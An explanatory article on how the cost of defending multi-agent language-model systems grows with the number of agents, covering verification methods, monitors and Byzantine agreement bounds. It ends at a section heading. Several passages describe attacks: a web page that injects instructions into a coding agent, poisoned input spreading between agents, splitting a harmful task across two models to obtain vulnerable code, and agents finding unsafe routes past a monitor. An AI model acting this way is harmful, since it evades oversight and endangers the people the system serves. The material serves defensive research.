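# How the computational cost of securing multi-agent systems grows with the number of agents

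## What grows as agents are added, and how the cost of defence is counted

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more programs, called agents, that can influence one another and that each choose and carry out actions without a person approving every step. A language model usually makes the decisions, though some systems use a learned policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that the agent acquired by trial and error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a language-model agent as a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Running many such loops takes money and time, and so does protecting them. The cost of protection rises with the number of agents, n, at a rate that depends mostly on what the defence has to examine.

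In a team of ten coding agents, one might split up the job, eight write code and one review it. Commercial coding products already start worker agents in roughly this way, according to Reid and colleagues. One worker might look up a software library and read a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to add a certain line to the login code. If the worker obeys, it becomes a compromised agent, meaning one that an attacker controls or has misled. Older work on distributed systems uses a stronger term, Byzantine, for an agent that may deviate from its instructions in any way.

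Where the harm can go next depends on the communication graph, in which each agent is a point and two points are linked if one agent can send messages to the other. An agent's degree is the number of links it has. If the workers and the reviewer communicate only with the coordinator, the coordinator has degree nine, every other agent has degree one, and the graph has nine links. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that one writes and another reads. All ten agents share a code repository, so in effect the graph has all 45 possible links.

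### Why ten secure agents may not make a secure team

Hardening each agent separately, for instance by filtering every web page before an agent reads it, leaves the reviewer exposed, since it never visited the page and received the bad line from an agent it trusted. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, warn that an agent harmless in isolation may leak secrets or break its rules after messages from an untrusted peer. They describe attacks in which one poisoned input copied itself from agent to agent until the whole group produced what the attacker wanted. They also describe a coding system in which a rogue assistant was able to add dangerous code bit by bit because the reviewing agent trusted it.

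A coalition, meaning a group of agents acting together, can also cause harm when no member does anything alarming alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to obtain vulnerable code from two language models, a capable one that strictly refused harmful requests and a weak one with its safeguards removed. Either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the success rate was 43% when the capable model handled the difficult parts and the weak one handled the objectionable parts. Both models and the percentages are long out of date, but the method only requires a task that can be split into innocent-looking pieces. Voting may not prevent this either, because, as Ko and colleagues point out, colluding agents can outvote the honest ones.

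Schroeder de Witt proposed the name multi-agent security for the study of such problems. His definition covers threats that emerge or grow when agents interact, directly or through a shared environment. It also covers defence, detection and governance; the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination; the design of secure protocols and environments; and the consequences of agents' interactions with people and institutions. The cost of defence falls under the trade-offs, and it is a problem of scale because the number of interactions grows faster than the number of agents.

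### Four counts

With n agents, a defence that inspects each agent has n things to check. One that inspects conversations between pairs has up to n(n−1)/2, and one that looks for any three agents working together has n(n−1)(n−2)/6 trios to check. A defence meant to rule out every bad situation must account for all the joint states, which are the possible combinations of every agent's state at a given moment. If each agent can be in k states, there are kⁿ joint states. The last row of the table uses k = 2, the smallest nontrivial case, which treats each agent as either "honest" or "compromised".

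| Quantity | Formula | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Possible links | n(n−1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| Coalitions of three | n(n−1)(n−2)/6 | 120 | 161,700 | 166,167,000 |
| Joint states, two per agent | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ |

If each agent has two possible states, a computer that examines a billion joint states a second would finish a ten-agent system in about a millionth of a second and a hundred-agent system in about 40 trillion years. Engineers who verify systems call this growth state explosion. A language-model agent has far more than two states, because its state includes all the text it has read so far.

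The row for coalitions understates the growth because it keeps the coalition at three members while the system grows. Three agents out of ten are 30% of the team. If the attacker still controls 30% of a hundred agents, the defender faces about 3 × 10²⁵ possible coalitions instead of 161,700. At least for a defence that checks coalitions one by one, the choice between assuming a fixed number of compromised agents and assuming a fixed share can therefore matter more than anything else about the defence.

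### Growth notation and hard problems

Computer scientists describe such differences with order-of-growth notation. A cost is O(n²), read "order n squared", if it stays below some fixed multiple of n² for every n beyond some starting size. The notation describes how the cost grows and leaves out the constant. O(n) is linear growth and O(n²) is quadratic; both are polynomial, meaning that n is raised to a fixed power. In exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, n is the exponent, so each added agent multiplies the cost. A computer a thousand times faster can handle about 32 times as many agents in the same time with a quadratic method, but only about ten more agents with a 2ⁿ method.

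The dropped constant matters at the sizes people use. Suppose one defence spends 1,000 tokens on each agent and another spends 2 tokens on each pair of agents. (Tokens are words or pieces of words, the units that language models read and write and that providers charge for.) The second defence grows quadratically, but it uses fewer tokens than the first up to about a thousand agents.

For some problems, nobody knows a polynomial method. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, explain this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. A post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational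 Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another; no known method is much faster than trying all groups of 300. A defender who suspects a coalition faces the same problem when searching a communication graph for a large group of agents that are all linked to one another. Among 1,000 agents there are more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300.

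P versus NP is the question of whether NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. It was still open in early December 2026, and Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. However, a problem's being NP-hard does not by itself mean that solving it takes exponential time. Many proofs of hardness rested on the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that it takes exponential time to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than any exponential, though still much faster than any polynomial. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the result brings nothing new for other NP-hard problems, such as finding the travelling salesman's shortest tour, where the best methods still take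 roughly 2ⁿ steps. Lower bounds that depended on the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. Practice has not changed either, because the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

NP-hardness concerns only methods that give the exact answer on every possible input. A defender can instead accept an approximate answer, use a method that is correct on the graphs that occur in practice, or design the system so that the hard cases cannot arise. Much of the work on reducing the computation needed for defence takes one of these approaches.

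### What a defence spends

For systems built on language models, the usual units are model calls and tokens. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a defence based on managing what an agent keeps in memory, lists the typical sources of overhead: additional model calls, checks by a validator, and the cleaning of incoming text. Protocols in which agents exchange messages to reach agreement are measured in messages and rounds. In each round, every agent reads its messages and replies. Delay is how long a task has to wait, and memory is how much the defence has to store. Training samples are the practice runs from which agents or detectors learn, which the developer has to carry out before the system does any work.

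Whether a defence appears to scale well can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose every agent sends every other agent a 200-token report for cross-checking. The delay is one round however many agents there are, but the amount of text to read grows. With ten agents, each reads 1,800 tokens per round. With a thousand, each reads almost 200,000, and the system reads about 200 million in total.

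A defence can also make agents less useful, which a token count alone does not measure. *AgentSys* compared several defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office-style tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. It reported each defence's attack success rate, which in that paper is the share of attacks that achieved their aim. CaMeL reduced the rate to zero, but the agent finished only about 30% of its ordinary tasks. With Spotlighting, a much lighter defence, the agent finished about 60% of those tasks, but about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

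Cost can be reported in three ways. Total cost is the computation used by the whole system. Cost per agent is the total divided by the number of agents, n. Overhead is what the defence adds to the cost of running the same system undefended, usually given as a percentage. If the defence's total cost and the system's own work both grow linearly with n, the overhead stays constant. To show what happens when the defence grows faster, we can compare three defences in a system where each agent uses 20,000 tokens for its own work: a 2,000-token check of every agent, a 200-token check of every link, and a 200-token check of every trio.

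| Overhead of checking | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent (2,000 tokens each) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Every possible link (200 tokens each) | 4.5% | 49.5% | 499.5% |
| Every trio (200 tokens each) | 12% | 1,617% | 166,167% |

At ten agents, checking the links is the bargain. At a thousand it costs five times as much as the work it protects.

The system's own work does not always grow linearly, though. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the token use for one run as O(n) when each agent has few links and O(n²) when most agents talk to most others. In a densely linked system, a defence whose work grows quadratically adds a steady percentage to the system's own work, and one whose work grows linearly adds a smaller percentage as agents are added. Because the total can rise a hundredfold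 for ten times the agents while the percentage stays flat, overhead is best read together with the total.

Published overheads vary widely. *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defence that looks for agents already infected by malicious messages, added 7.2% to the tokens the models read and 9.3% to those they wrote. *MAS-Shield* (2025) describes the cost of having a committee of agents vote or debate at every step as "often exceeding the cost of the task itself".

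### What the money buys

Two defences with the same overhead may offer very different kinds of protection. A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that holds against every attacker within stated limits, for example that no coalition of up to f agents can make the honest ones reach different decisions. Statistical assurance is a measured or calculated probability of catching or resisting attacks of a given kind. *INFA-Guard* provides statistical assurance. In a system of 20 agents, its attack success rate, which measures how far malicious behaviour had spread, reached 20.9% without a defence and was 9.1% in the third round with one. An attacker who studies the defence may achieve a higher rate than 9.1%.

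The chance of catching every compromised agent also falls as their number grows. If a check catches a compromised agent 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it catches all of ten compromised agents with a probability of about 90%, and all of a hundred with a probability of about 37%, which is poor where one missed agent is enough to do the damage. A second independent check of every agent would bring the probability for a hundred back to 99% for twice the computation. But errors are often shared. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second check by a similar model may therefore take as much computation as the first and add little.

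A theorem about scaling covers every number of agents, but only under its assumptions, and it often leaves the constants open. Experiments supply the constants over a short range. *SAIGuard* (2026) tested its defence with 20, 50 and 80 agents, which is large for an experiment with language models. Extrapolating beyond the measured range is risky. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* measured the tokens used to choose the tasks from which a team learns which links to keep: 0.8 million with 6 agents, 2.8 million with 10 and 13.0 million with 20. This growth is somewhat steeper than quadratic. Exactly quadratic growth from the last point would mean about 33 billion tokens at 1,000 agents, while continuing the trend of the three measurements would mean more than 100 billion.

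Simulations can reach populations of thousands or millions, usually by replacing each agent with a few simple rules, so their results are only as accurate as those rules. Field measurements avoid this simplification, but there is little to measure yet. The organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 often had many agents but seldom connected them deliberately, with coding the main exception. This lack of field data makes it hard to know which attacks are worth defending against. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, cautions that a weakness shown in a benchmark may not be common in deployed systems.

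## Proofs about verifying a system for every possible behaviour

Formal verification can prove, before a system runs, that no sequence of actions by its agents breaks a stated rule. The most automatic form is model checking, in which a program searches every state the system could reach. For a multi-agent system, these are the joint states of its agents. Researchers have found several ways to get the same proof without searching every joint state, but nearly all of them require the agents to be simple, alike or both, and language-model agents are very complex.

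### Searching every joint state

Suppose two agents share the key to a database and must never both hold it at once. An engineer first describes each agent as a finite machine, which is a list of states and the moves between them. Each agent here has three states. An idle agent that sees the key is free becomes ready, a ready agent takes the key and becomes a holder, and a holder returns the key and becomes idle.

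The model checker combines the two machines into one with nine joint states, each a pair such as (idle, ready). In each move, one of the agents changes its state. The rule becomes the precise property that the system never reaches (holding, holding). Starting from (idle, idle), the checker lists every joint state that the system can reach in one move, then in two, and so on, skipping those it has already visited. It reaches (holding, holding) after four moves. The first agent finds that the key is free, the second does too, and then both take it. The checker reports this sequence as a counterexample, which shows the engineer what to repair. Ordinary testing would reveal the fault only if the two agents happened to act in an order like this.

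Combining looking and taking into a single move fixes the problem. Each agent then needs only two states, idle and holding, and an exhaustive search finds only three joint states. That amounts to a proof, since no run of the system, however long, can leave those three states.

Combining more machines in this way produces the state explosion, but how many of the kⁿ joint states a system can reach depends on how tightly the agents constrain one another. With 20 agents, the faulty design can reach all 3²⁰ joint states, or about 3.5 billion. The repaired design can reach only 21 of about a million, because at most one agent holds the key at any time. Agents that work mostly independently will reach nearly every combination.

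Describing twenty machines takes only twice as much text as describing ten, but the search grows much more. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) reports that the difficulty of model checking, relative to the length of such a compact description, ranges from PSPACE-complete to undecidable. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. The key rule falls into this class because a single joint state is short to write down. A checker can explore the possible runs while remembering only a modest number of joint states, although it has to revisit many of them repeatedly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm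 can answer every case of it correctly. Some questions about strategy are undecidable, such as whether a team can force a given outcome when each member sees only part of the situation but remembers everything they have seen.

However, verifying a system can take less computation than its number of joint states suggests. Symbolic model checkers store large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them, which works well when the system has a regular structure. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) ran one such checker on simulated robots that each drive along their own track with a faulty position sensor. The check took 18 seconds for 30 robots, which had about 1.3 × 10²⁷ joint states, and 868 seconds for 60 robots. With 90 robots, the checker had not finished building the model after an hour.

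### Twenty agents with ten states each

Twenty agents with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states, and listing them at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years. If the agents are identical, the key rule depends only on how many of them hold the key, so the checker can record just the number of agents in each state. There are C(n+k−1, k−1) ways to distribute n identical agents over k states, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For twenty agents and ten states, this is C(29, 9), or 10,015,005, and the search would take about a hundredth of a second at the same rate.

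The reduction is sound if swapping any two agents never changes what can happen next or whether the rule holds. The agents must run the same program, start in the same state and have interchangeable connections, and the rule must apply to all of them in the same way. Connections are interchangeable if all 20 agents can message one another or if all communicate through one hub. In a ring, only rotations and reflections preserve the connections, so the reduction is at most a factor of 40 instead of about ten trillion.

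A compromised agent does not behave like the others, so security problems usually break the symmetry between agents. The checker can keep a separate set of counts for each kind of agent. If a rule concerns one particular agent, such as a rule that agent 7 never learns a password, the checker follows that agent individually and counts the rest.

| What the checker records for 20 agents with 10 states each | Joint states |
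|---|---|
| The state of every agent | 10²⁰ |
| How many agents are in each state | 10,015,005 |
| The state of one named agent, and counts for the other 19 | 69,069,000 |
| Counts for 18 honest agents, and separate counts for 2 compromised ones | 257,775,375 |

With ten states per agent, the number of combinations of counts grows roughly as n⁹. This is polynomial but still steep, and a hundred identical agents have about 4.3 trillion combinations. The method also helps less when each agent has many states, because it can reduce the number of combinations by at most a factor of n!, the number of ways to order n agents. For 20 agents that limit is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so if each had a million states, more than 10¹⁰¹ combinations would remain.

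Symmetry can shorten the rule being checked as well as the search. The robots' rule in the 2013 experiment covered every ordered pair of robots, and 60 robots form 3,540 such pairs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved that when the agents are identical, checking the rule for robots 1 and 2 is enough.

### Simplifying the agents and ignoring the order

When the agents differ, an engineer can instead simplify each one before combining them. Jamroga and Kim built a tool that lets the user choose variables to delete from an agent's description, such as a voter's memory of which candidate she chose. The tool writes a simplified model that allows everything the original could do and possibly more. If a rule holds on every run of this model, it also holds in the original system. If the rule fails, the failure may come from a run that the original could never produce. The tool can also write a model that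 allows only a subset of the original runs, so a rule that fails there also fails in the original. If neither model gives a conclusive result, the user has to choose different variables.

One of their tests was closely related to security. A ring of AI agents learned from data and shared what they had learned, while an attacker could impersonate any one of them and always passed on the worst possible model. They verified that at least one agent ends up compromised on every possible run. The simplified version kept a single variable for each learning agent, the quality of its model.

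| Agents, including the attacker | Joint states, full model | Time | Joint states, simplified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,917 | 0.1 s | 555 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 460,000 | 1.5 s | 10,247 | 0.1 s |
| 5 | 21 million | 123 s | 150,000 | 1.2 s |
| 6 | out of memory | – | 2.8 million | 42 s |
| 7 | out of memory | – | 41 million | 682 s |
| 8 | out of memory | – | out of memory | – |

With five agents, the simplification removed more than 99% of the joint states, but it let the method handle only two more agents because the number of joint states still grew exponentially. Each added agent multiplied that number by about 16 in the simplified model, compared with about 50 in the full model.

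Partial-order reduction skips redundant orderings of the agents' steps without changing the agents. If 20 agents each take one step that affects no other agent, there are 20! possible orders, which pass through 2²⁰ joint states. All the orders end in the same state, so the checker can follow just one of them and visit 21 states. This is sound only if the steps are independent and the rule being checked does not depend on their order or exact number. Steps by coding agents that write to the same repository are not independent when one agent's edit changes what another reads. Jamroga and Kim judge that reductions that lose no information, including this one, are usually too weak to make verification feasible.

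### One proof for any number of agents

All of these methods check one size of system at a time, so a company that adds an agent needs a new proof. Parameterised verification is the problem of deciding whether a rule holds for every number of agents. Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can do this in general. A standard argument for results of this kind uses a chain of n agents, each storing one symbol and passing control to a neighbour, to imitate a computer with n cells of memory. The rule "the computation never finishes" holds for every n exactly when the program never finishes however much memory it has, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

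Checking small systems does not prove that larger ones are safe. Suppose each agent requests a key only once, and a program issues keys from a pool of two. At the third request, the program reissues the first key without checking whether an agent still holds it. Every system of two agents is safe, but in any system of three or more, two agents can hold the same key at once. Extending a result from small systems to all sizes requires a cutoff, which is a number of agents, c, such that a rule that holds for c agents also holds for any larger number.

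Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved in 2013 that one class of systems always has a very small cutoff. The agents in these systems must be identical, and each action must be either one that a single agent performs alone or one that all of them perform together. If a rule mentions m agents and does not refer to the exact next step, it holds in every system of m or more agents if and only if it holds in the system with exactly m, so the cutoff for a rule about pairs is two.

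The proof compares runs of the small and the large system. Deleting all but m agents from a run of the large system leaves a possible run of the small one, because the deleted agents' solo actions had no effect on the others. Conversely, a run of the small system can be extended to any number of agents by having each added agent copy agent 1 move by move. Whenever all the agents must act together, agent 1 can take part, so its copies can too. The m agents can therefore behave in the same ways in both systems. Applied to the robots, the theorem replaced a check that took 868 seconds for 60 robots with one that took less than a tenth of a second and covered any number of robots.

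The key-issuing program falls outside this class because one agent's request changes what another receives. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) develops cutoff procedures for three broader classes, which differ in how agents interact with one another and with a shared environment. Systems in two of these classes may not have a cutoff. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) points out that the procedure then has to test for a cutoff and stops without an answer if the test fails.

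The extension that comes nearest to the problem of compromised agents is Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2017 paper, *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*. They fixed the share of faulty agents but left the total number of agents open. To do this, they added a start-up phase to the model that makes one agent faulty for every so many sound ones, so that a standard parameterised checker examines only systems with the right share. They tested this on an algorithm that keeps a robot swarm together. A faulty robot could get stuck in one direction, misjudge whether it had neighbours, or fail to change its mode of movement. With one robot in four faulty, every sound robot kept regaining contact with the swarm, whatever the swarm's size, but that guarantee failed with one in three faulty.

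This is a worst-case guarantee against a fixed share of bad agents, and the computation it requires does not depend on n. But it covers only the listed faults on a five-by-five grid. A Byzantine agent could behave in ways not on the list, such as giving different neighbours different information. Agreement protocols are designed to withstand this kind of behaviour.

Felli and colleagues do not use cutoffs. Their method uses a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a program that decides whether a logical formula about objects such as numbers and arrays can be true. They store the agents' states in arrays of unlimited length and write the forbidden situation as a formula, for example "there are two trains in the tunnel". The method then works backwards, computing a formula for all the situations that can lead to the forbidden one in one step, then in two steps, and so on. If the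 formula includes a possible starting state, the system is unsafe. If a further step adds no new situations and no starting state has been found, the system is safe for every number of agents, because the formulas never fix that number.

When only some of the agents need to act at a time, the answers are always correct, and the method finds every real violation. When all agents that can act must do so at once, an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. The search could also go on forever, but Felli and colleagues proved that it ends if no condition compares one agent's variable directly with another's. "Agent 1 and agent 2 hold the same key" is such a comparison. If the list of keys is fixed, an engineer can avoid the comparison by writing "both hold key A, or both hold key B" and so on, which makes the formula longer.

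The cost now depends on how many kinds of agent there are. Verifying a model with any number of ordinary and priority trains took 6.7 seconds. With four copies of the ordinary kind, it took 58 seconds. In a model of a robot swarm attacking a defended position, going from three kinds of robot to four raised the number of solver calls from over 800,000 to 4 million. This approach could help a company with a thousand copies of one agent but would not help one with fifty differently built agents.

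### Agents that contain neural networks

All the proofs so far assume that someone can write down an agent's states and moves. If a neural network decides what an agent does, the model has to include the network. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) shows how to do this for any number of identical agents in which a network interprets the situation and ordinary code selects the action. The method replaces all but a few agents with one "zero-one" agent, which records for each possible state whether at least one of the replaced agents is in it, but not how many are. Leaving out the number is sound in this setting because an agent can observe which actions the others took but not who took them or how many did.

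The rules can cover only a fixed number of steps, because verification is undecidable without such a limit. The networks were also tiny, with one input and two layers of four neurons. In the test, agents decided whether to guard their colony, which harmed their own health, or to rest. Checking whether two agents could both survive four steps took 2.3 seconds in a system of four agents and 17.7 seconds with five, and did not finish within an hour with six. The zero-one method removes the dependence on the number of agents, but one check of the abstract agent took 37 minutes.

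*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) covers networks with memory and can check rules without a time limit, such as whether an agent stays in a safe region forever. Its method works for several interacting agents if a finite set of piecewise-linear constraints describes the whole system. Networks built from simple threshold units meet this condition, but language models do not because their attention layers multiply computed quantities together and apply exponentials.

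The number of possible states is a more basic obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens, and each is a possible state of a single language-model agent. Merging identical agents does not reduce that number. *SoK* also proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary agent, whether it will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. The proof uses an agent instructed to simulate some program and delete the file system if the program ever finishes. Predicting whether this agent misbehaves would require solving Turing's halting problem. A real agent has limited memory and a limited number of steps, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, although searching all its possible states would still be infeasible. More importantly, the theorem limits our ability to predict what an agent will attempt, but not our ability to block the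 attempt.

### Proofs about the rules around a language model

In the repaired key design, a small lock program hands out the key, so no two agents can hold it at once, whatever they say and whoever controls them. The proof is about the lock program and assumes that each model may send any request. If the models had to check that the key was free before taking it, the proof would fail as soon as an attacker persuaded one of them to skip the check.

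*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) turns this idea into a test for systems in which agents delegate work to one another. To pass, a system must prevent an agent from exceeding the authority it was explicitly given, or using stolen credentials elsewhere, even if an attacker completely controls the agent's output. Of four widely used agent frameworks, three had no built-in confinement of this kind and one had only partial confinement.

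Several projects from 2026 prove such properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Tether* (2026) monitors agents' actions against a written policy. In its experiments, the policy had 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. A language model tries to prove by induction that the policy never lets a forbidden situation arise. It must show that the situation is absent at the start, and that if it is absent before an action, it is still absent afterwards, whatever the action. Lean checks the result, so an error by the model cannot produce a false proof.

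A proof by induction covers sequences of actions of any length. If the actions of all agents pass through the same monitor, adding agents only makes the sequence longer. The same proof therefore holds as long as the policy doesn't change, and no one has to search the joint states of the models. The work of checking actions as they happen still grows, in proportion to the number of actions if each check takes a fixed amount of computation.

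A permission proof gives a narrower guarantee because it covers only what agents may do, and a permitted action can still do harm. In the coding team, the compromised worker was allowed to edit the login code, and the reviewer was allowed to approve the edit, so a correct policy might have let the bad line through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses Lean to prove, among other things, that an agent cannot use a one-time approval twice. The paper states that its proofs assume whoever issues approvals is honest, and that they do not cover the agent's intent, the cryptographic code or recovery after a crash.

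Timing faults like the one in the first key design also occur in language-model systems. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes an agent that reads a travel date and spends several seconds drafting a booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date through another agent, and the first agent books the old date. Khan formalised four faults in which agents act on outdated or inconsistent shared information, and used a model checker to find an example of each. Two agents, two memory cells and four operations were enough, because one bad run demonstrates a fault. To prove that software detects or prevents the faults, Khan instead used deductive proof about the code, which involved proving 274 separate statements.

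One way to prevent faults is to lock shared information while an agent works on it, which used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now old models. Another is to let agents work freely and reject results based on outdated information, which added about 8% overhead on one workload and made no measurable difference on the others. The proofs assume that a model given the same input always produces the same output. Some systems ensure this by recording and replaying outputs, but in systems that don't, Khan's detectors may miss some faults.

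Other developers check a system while it runs instead of proving how it will behave. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), software checks each message between negotiating agents against fixed rules. These checks are fast enough for live use, but give no assurance about situations that have not yet come up.

All these methods also depend on the rules being stated correctly. In *FAVA* (2026), a language model translates a task into structured permissions, and an SMT solver then decides what the agent may do. The solver's decisions follow from those permissions, so if the translation is wrong, it will enforce the wrong ones. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and considered this step the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the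 right meaning.

Even correct rules can leave an agent with little useful to do. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That figure comes from a single study, and the reviewers gave it their lowest grade for certainty.

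## Proofs about agreement and network structure when some agents are compromised

A lock program or a monitor protects a system only if every agent has to go through it and no attacker controls it. Without such a program, the agents must agree among themselves on decisions such as whether to merge a code change, even though some of them may be compromised and tell different agents different things. Theorems about distributed systems, several from the 1980s, establish how many compromised agents a group can withstand and how many messages this takes. The theorems do not depend on what happens inside an agent, so they also cover agents driven by language models.

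### Why the limit is one third

In Byzantine agreement, each of n agents starts with an input, such as "merge" or "reject", and up to f of the agents are compromised. A protocol solves the problem if every honest agent eventually decides, no two honest agents decide differently, and, whenever all honest agents start with the same input, they decide on that input. In the most common settings, this requires n ≥ 3f + 1, so 10 agents can tolerate up to 3 compromised ones, 100 can tolerate 33, and 1,000 can tolerate 333.

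One of these settings is partial synchrony, in which messages may be late for an unknown length of time before they start arriving on time. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) presents a protocol designed for it. An agent in this setting cannot wait for more than n − f answers, because the f compromised agents may never send any. But the f agents that have not answered may be honest and merely slow. Two honest agents may therefore decide after hearing from different groups of n − f agents, which can share as few as n − 2f members. If those shared members are all compromised, they can support "merge" in one group and "reject" in the other. The overlap is certain to include an honest agent only if n − 2f is greater than f, so n must be greater than 3f.

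Three agents, for example, cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them is compromised. Suppose A wants to merge, B wants to reject, and the network delays the messages between A and B. The compromised agent, C, tells A that it wants to merge and tells B that it wants to reject. As far as A can tell, B has failed and the two remaining agents agree, so A has to merge. By the same reasoning, B has to reject.

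The limit is also one third when messages always arrive on time but agents cannot sign them. *Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) credits this result to Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, who gave a short proof in 1986. The proof supposes that some protocol lets three agents, A, B and C, withstand one compromised member. It takes two copies of each agent, one with input 0 and one with input 1, and links the six in a ring: A0, B0, C0, A1, B1, C1 and back to A0. Each agent still communicates with one copy of each of the other two, so it can run the protocol as usual. To any two neighbours, the other four agents together look like a single compromised agent. B0 and C0 both have input 0, so they must decide 0. A1 and B1 both have input 1, so they must decide 1. But C0 and A1 are also neighbours, so they must agree, which is a contradiction. The argument extends to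 larger groups because each of the three agents can simulate f agents.

Digital signatures change this second result because an agent that receives two contradictory signed messages from C can show them to others as proof. If the designer can also be sure that messages are never late, agreement is possible as long as fewer than half of the agents are compromised. For 1,000 agents, this would raise the limit from 333 to 499.

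The theorems do not establish how likely an attacker is to exceed the limit. If a thousand agents are copies of one model and all read the same poisoned page, the attacker may compromise most of them at once. Agreement also does not guarantee a correct decision, because when the honest agents start with different inputs, the protocol may settle on either one.

### The smallest possible number of messages

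A protocol is deterministic if its agents make no random choices. In 1985, Dolev and Reischuk proved that every deterministic protocol for Byzantine agreement needs on the order of f² + n messages in the worst case, where n is the number of agents and f is the number the attacker controls. If f is a fixed share of n, the number of messages grows with the square of n.

Lewis-Pye gives a simplified version of the proof, which compares two runs of the protocol. In the first run, the attacker controls a group of about f/2 agents, which follow the protocol except that they ignore every message they receive and send none to one another. If the honest agents send at least f/2 messages to each member of the group, they send at least (f/2)² messages in total, and the bound holds. Otherwise, some member p receives fewer than f/2 messages. In the second run, p is honest, and the attacker controls the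 rest of the group, which behaves as before, plus the agents that sent messages to p in the first run. Those agents now send nothing to p but otherwise follow the protocol. The attacker still controls no more than f agents. The remaining honest agents cannot tell the two runs apart, because an agent that receives nothing behaves just like one that ignores everything. They therefore reach the same decision as in the first run, but p has received no messages and cannot know what they decided.

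This argument shows that at least 289 messages are necessary with 100 agents and f = 33, and at least 27,889 with 1,000 agents and f = 333. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit and Gilbert, 2023) proves that a bound of order f² applies to every non-trivial form of agreement, so designers cannot avoid it by weakening the condition on inputs. Some protocols meet the bound even under partial synchrony. The one in *Quadratic worst-case message complexity for State Machine Replication* (Lewis-Pye, 2022) sends on the order of n² messages in the worst case but only on the order of n on average.

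These protocols also have a minimum delay. *Byzantine Consensus is Θ(n^2)* (2022) cites a proof by Dolev and Strong that any such protocol has runs lasting f + 1 rounds, even when messages arrive on time. For 1,000 agents that could mean 334 rounds, which would take nearly an hour if each round included a ten-second reply from a language model.

In 2026, Lewis-Pye also worked out which part of reaching agreement requires quadratic communication. If honest agents making up a small fraction ε of the system may end up with the wrong answer, a deterministic protocol can work with on the order of n log n bits of communication, provided that fewer than n(1/3 − ε) agents are compromised. Making sure that every honest agent learns the outcome takes one more exchange among all the agents, followed by a majority vote, and this exchange accounts for the quadratic growth. The n log n protocol is not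 yet a practical improvement, because each agent communicates with a large, random-looking sample of others. The sample's size depends on ε but not on n. Working through the proof with ε at 10% gives a sample of more than 50,000, so the method as proved would not reduce communication in a system of a thousand agents.

### Voting through everyone, a leader or a committee

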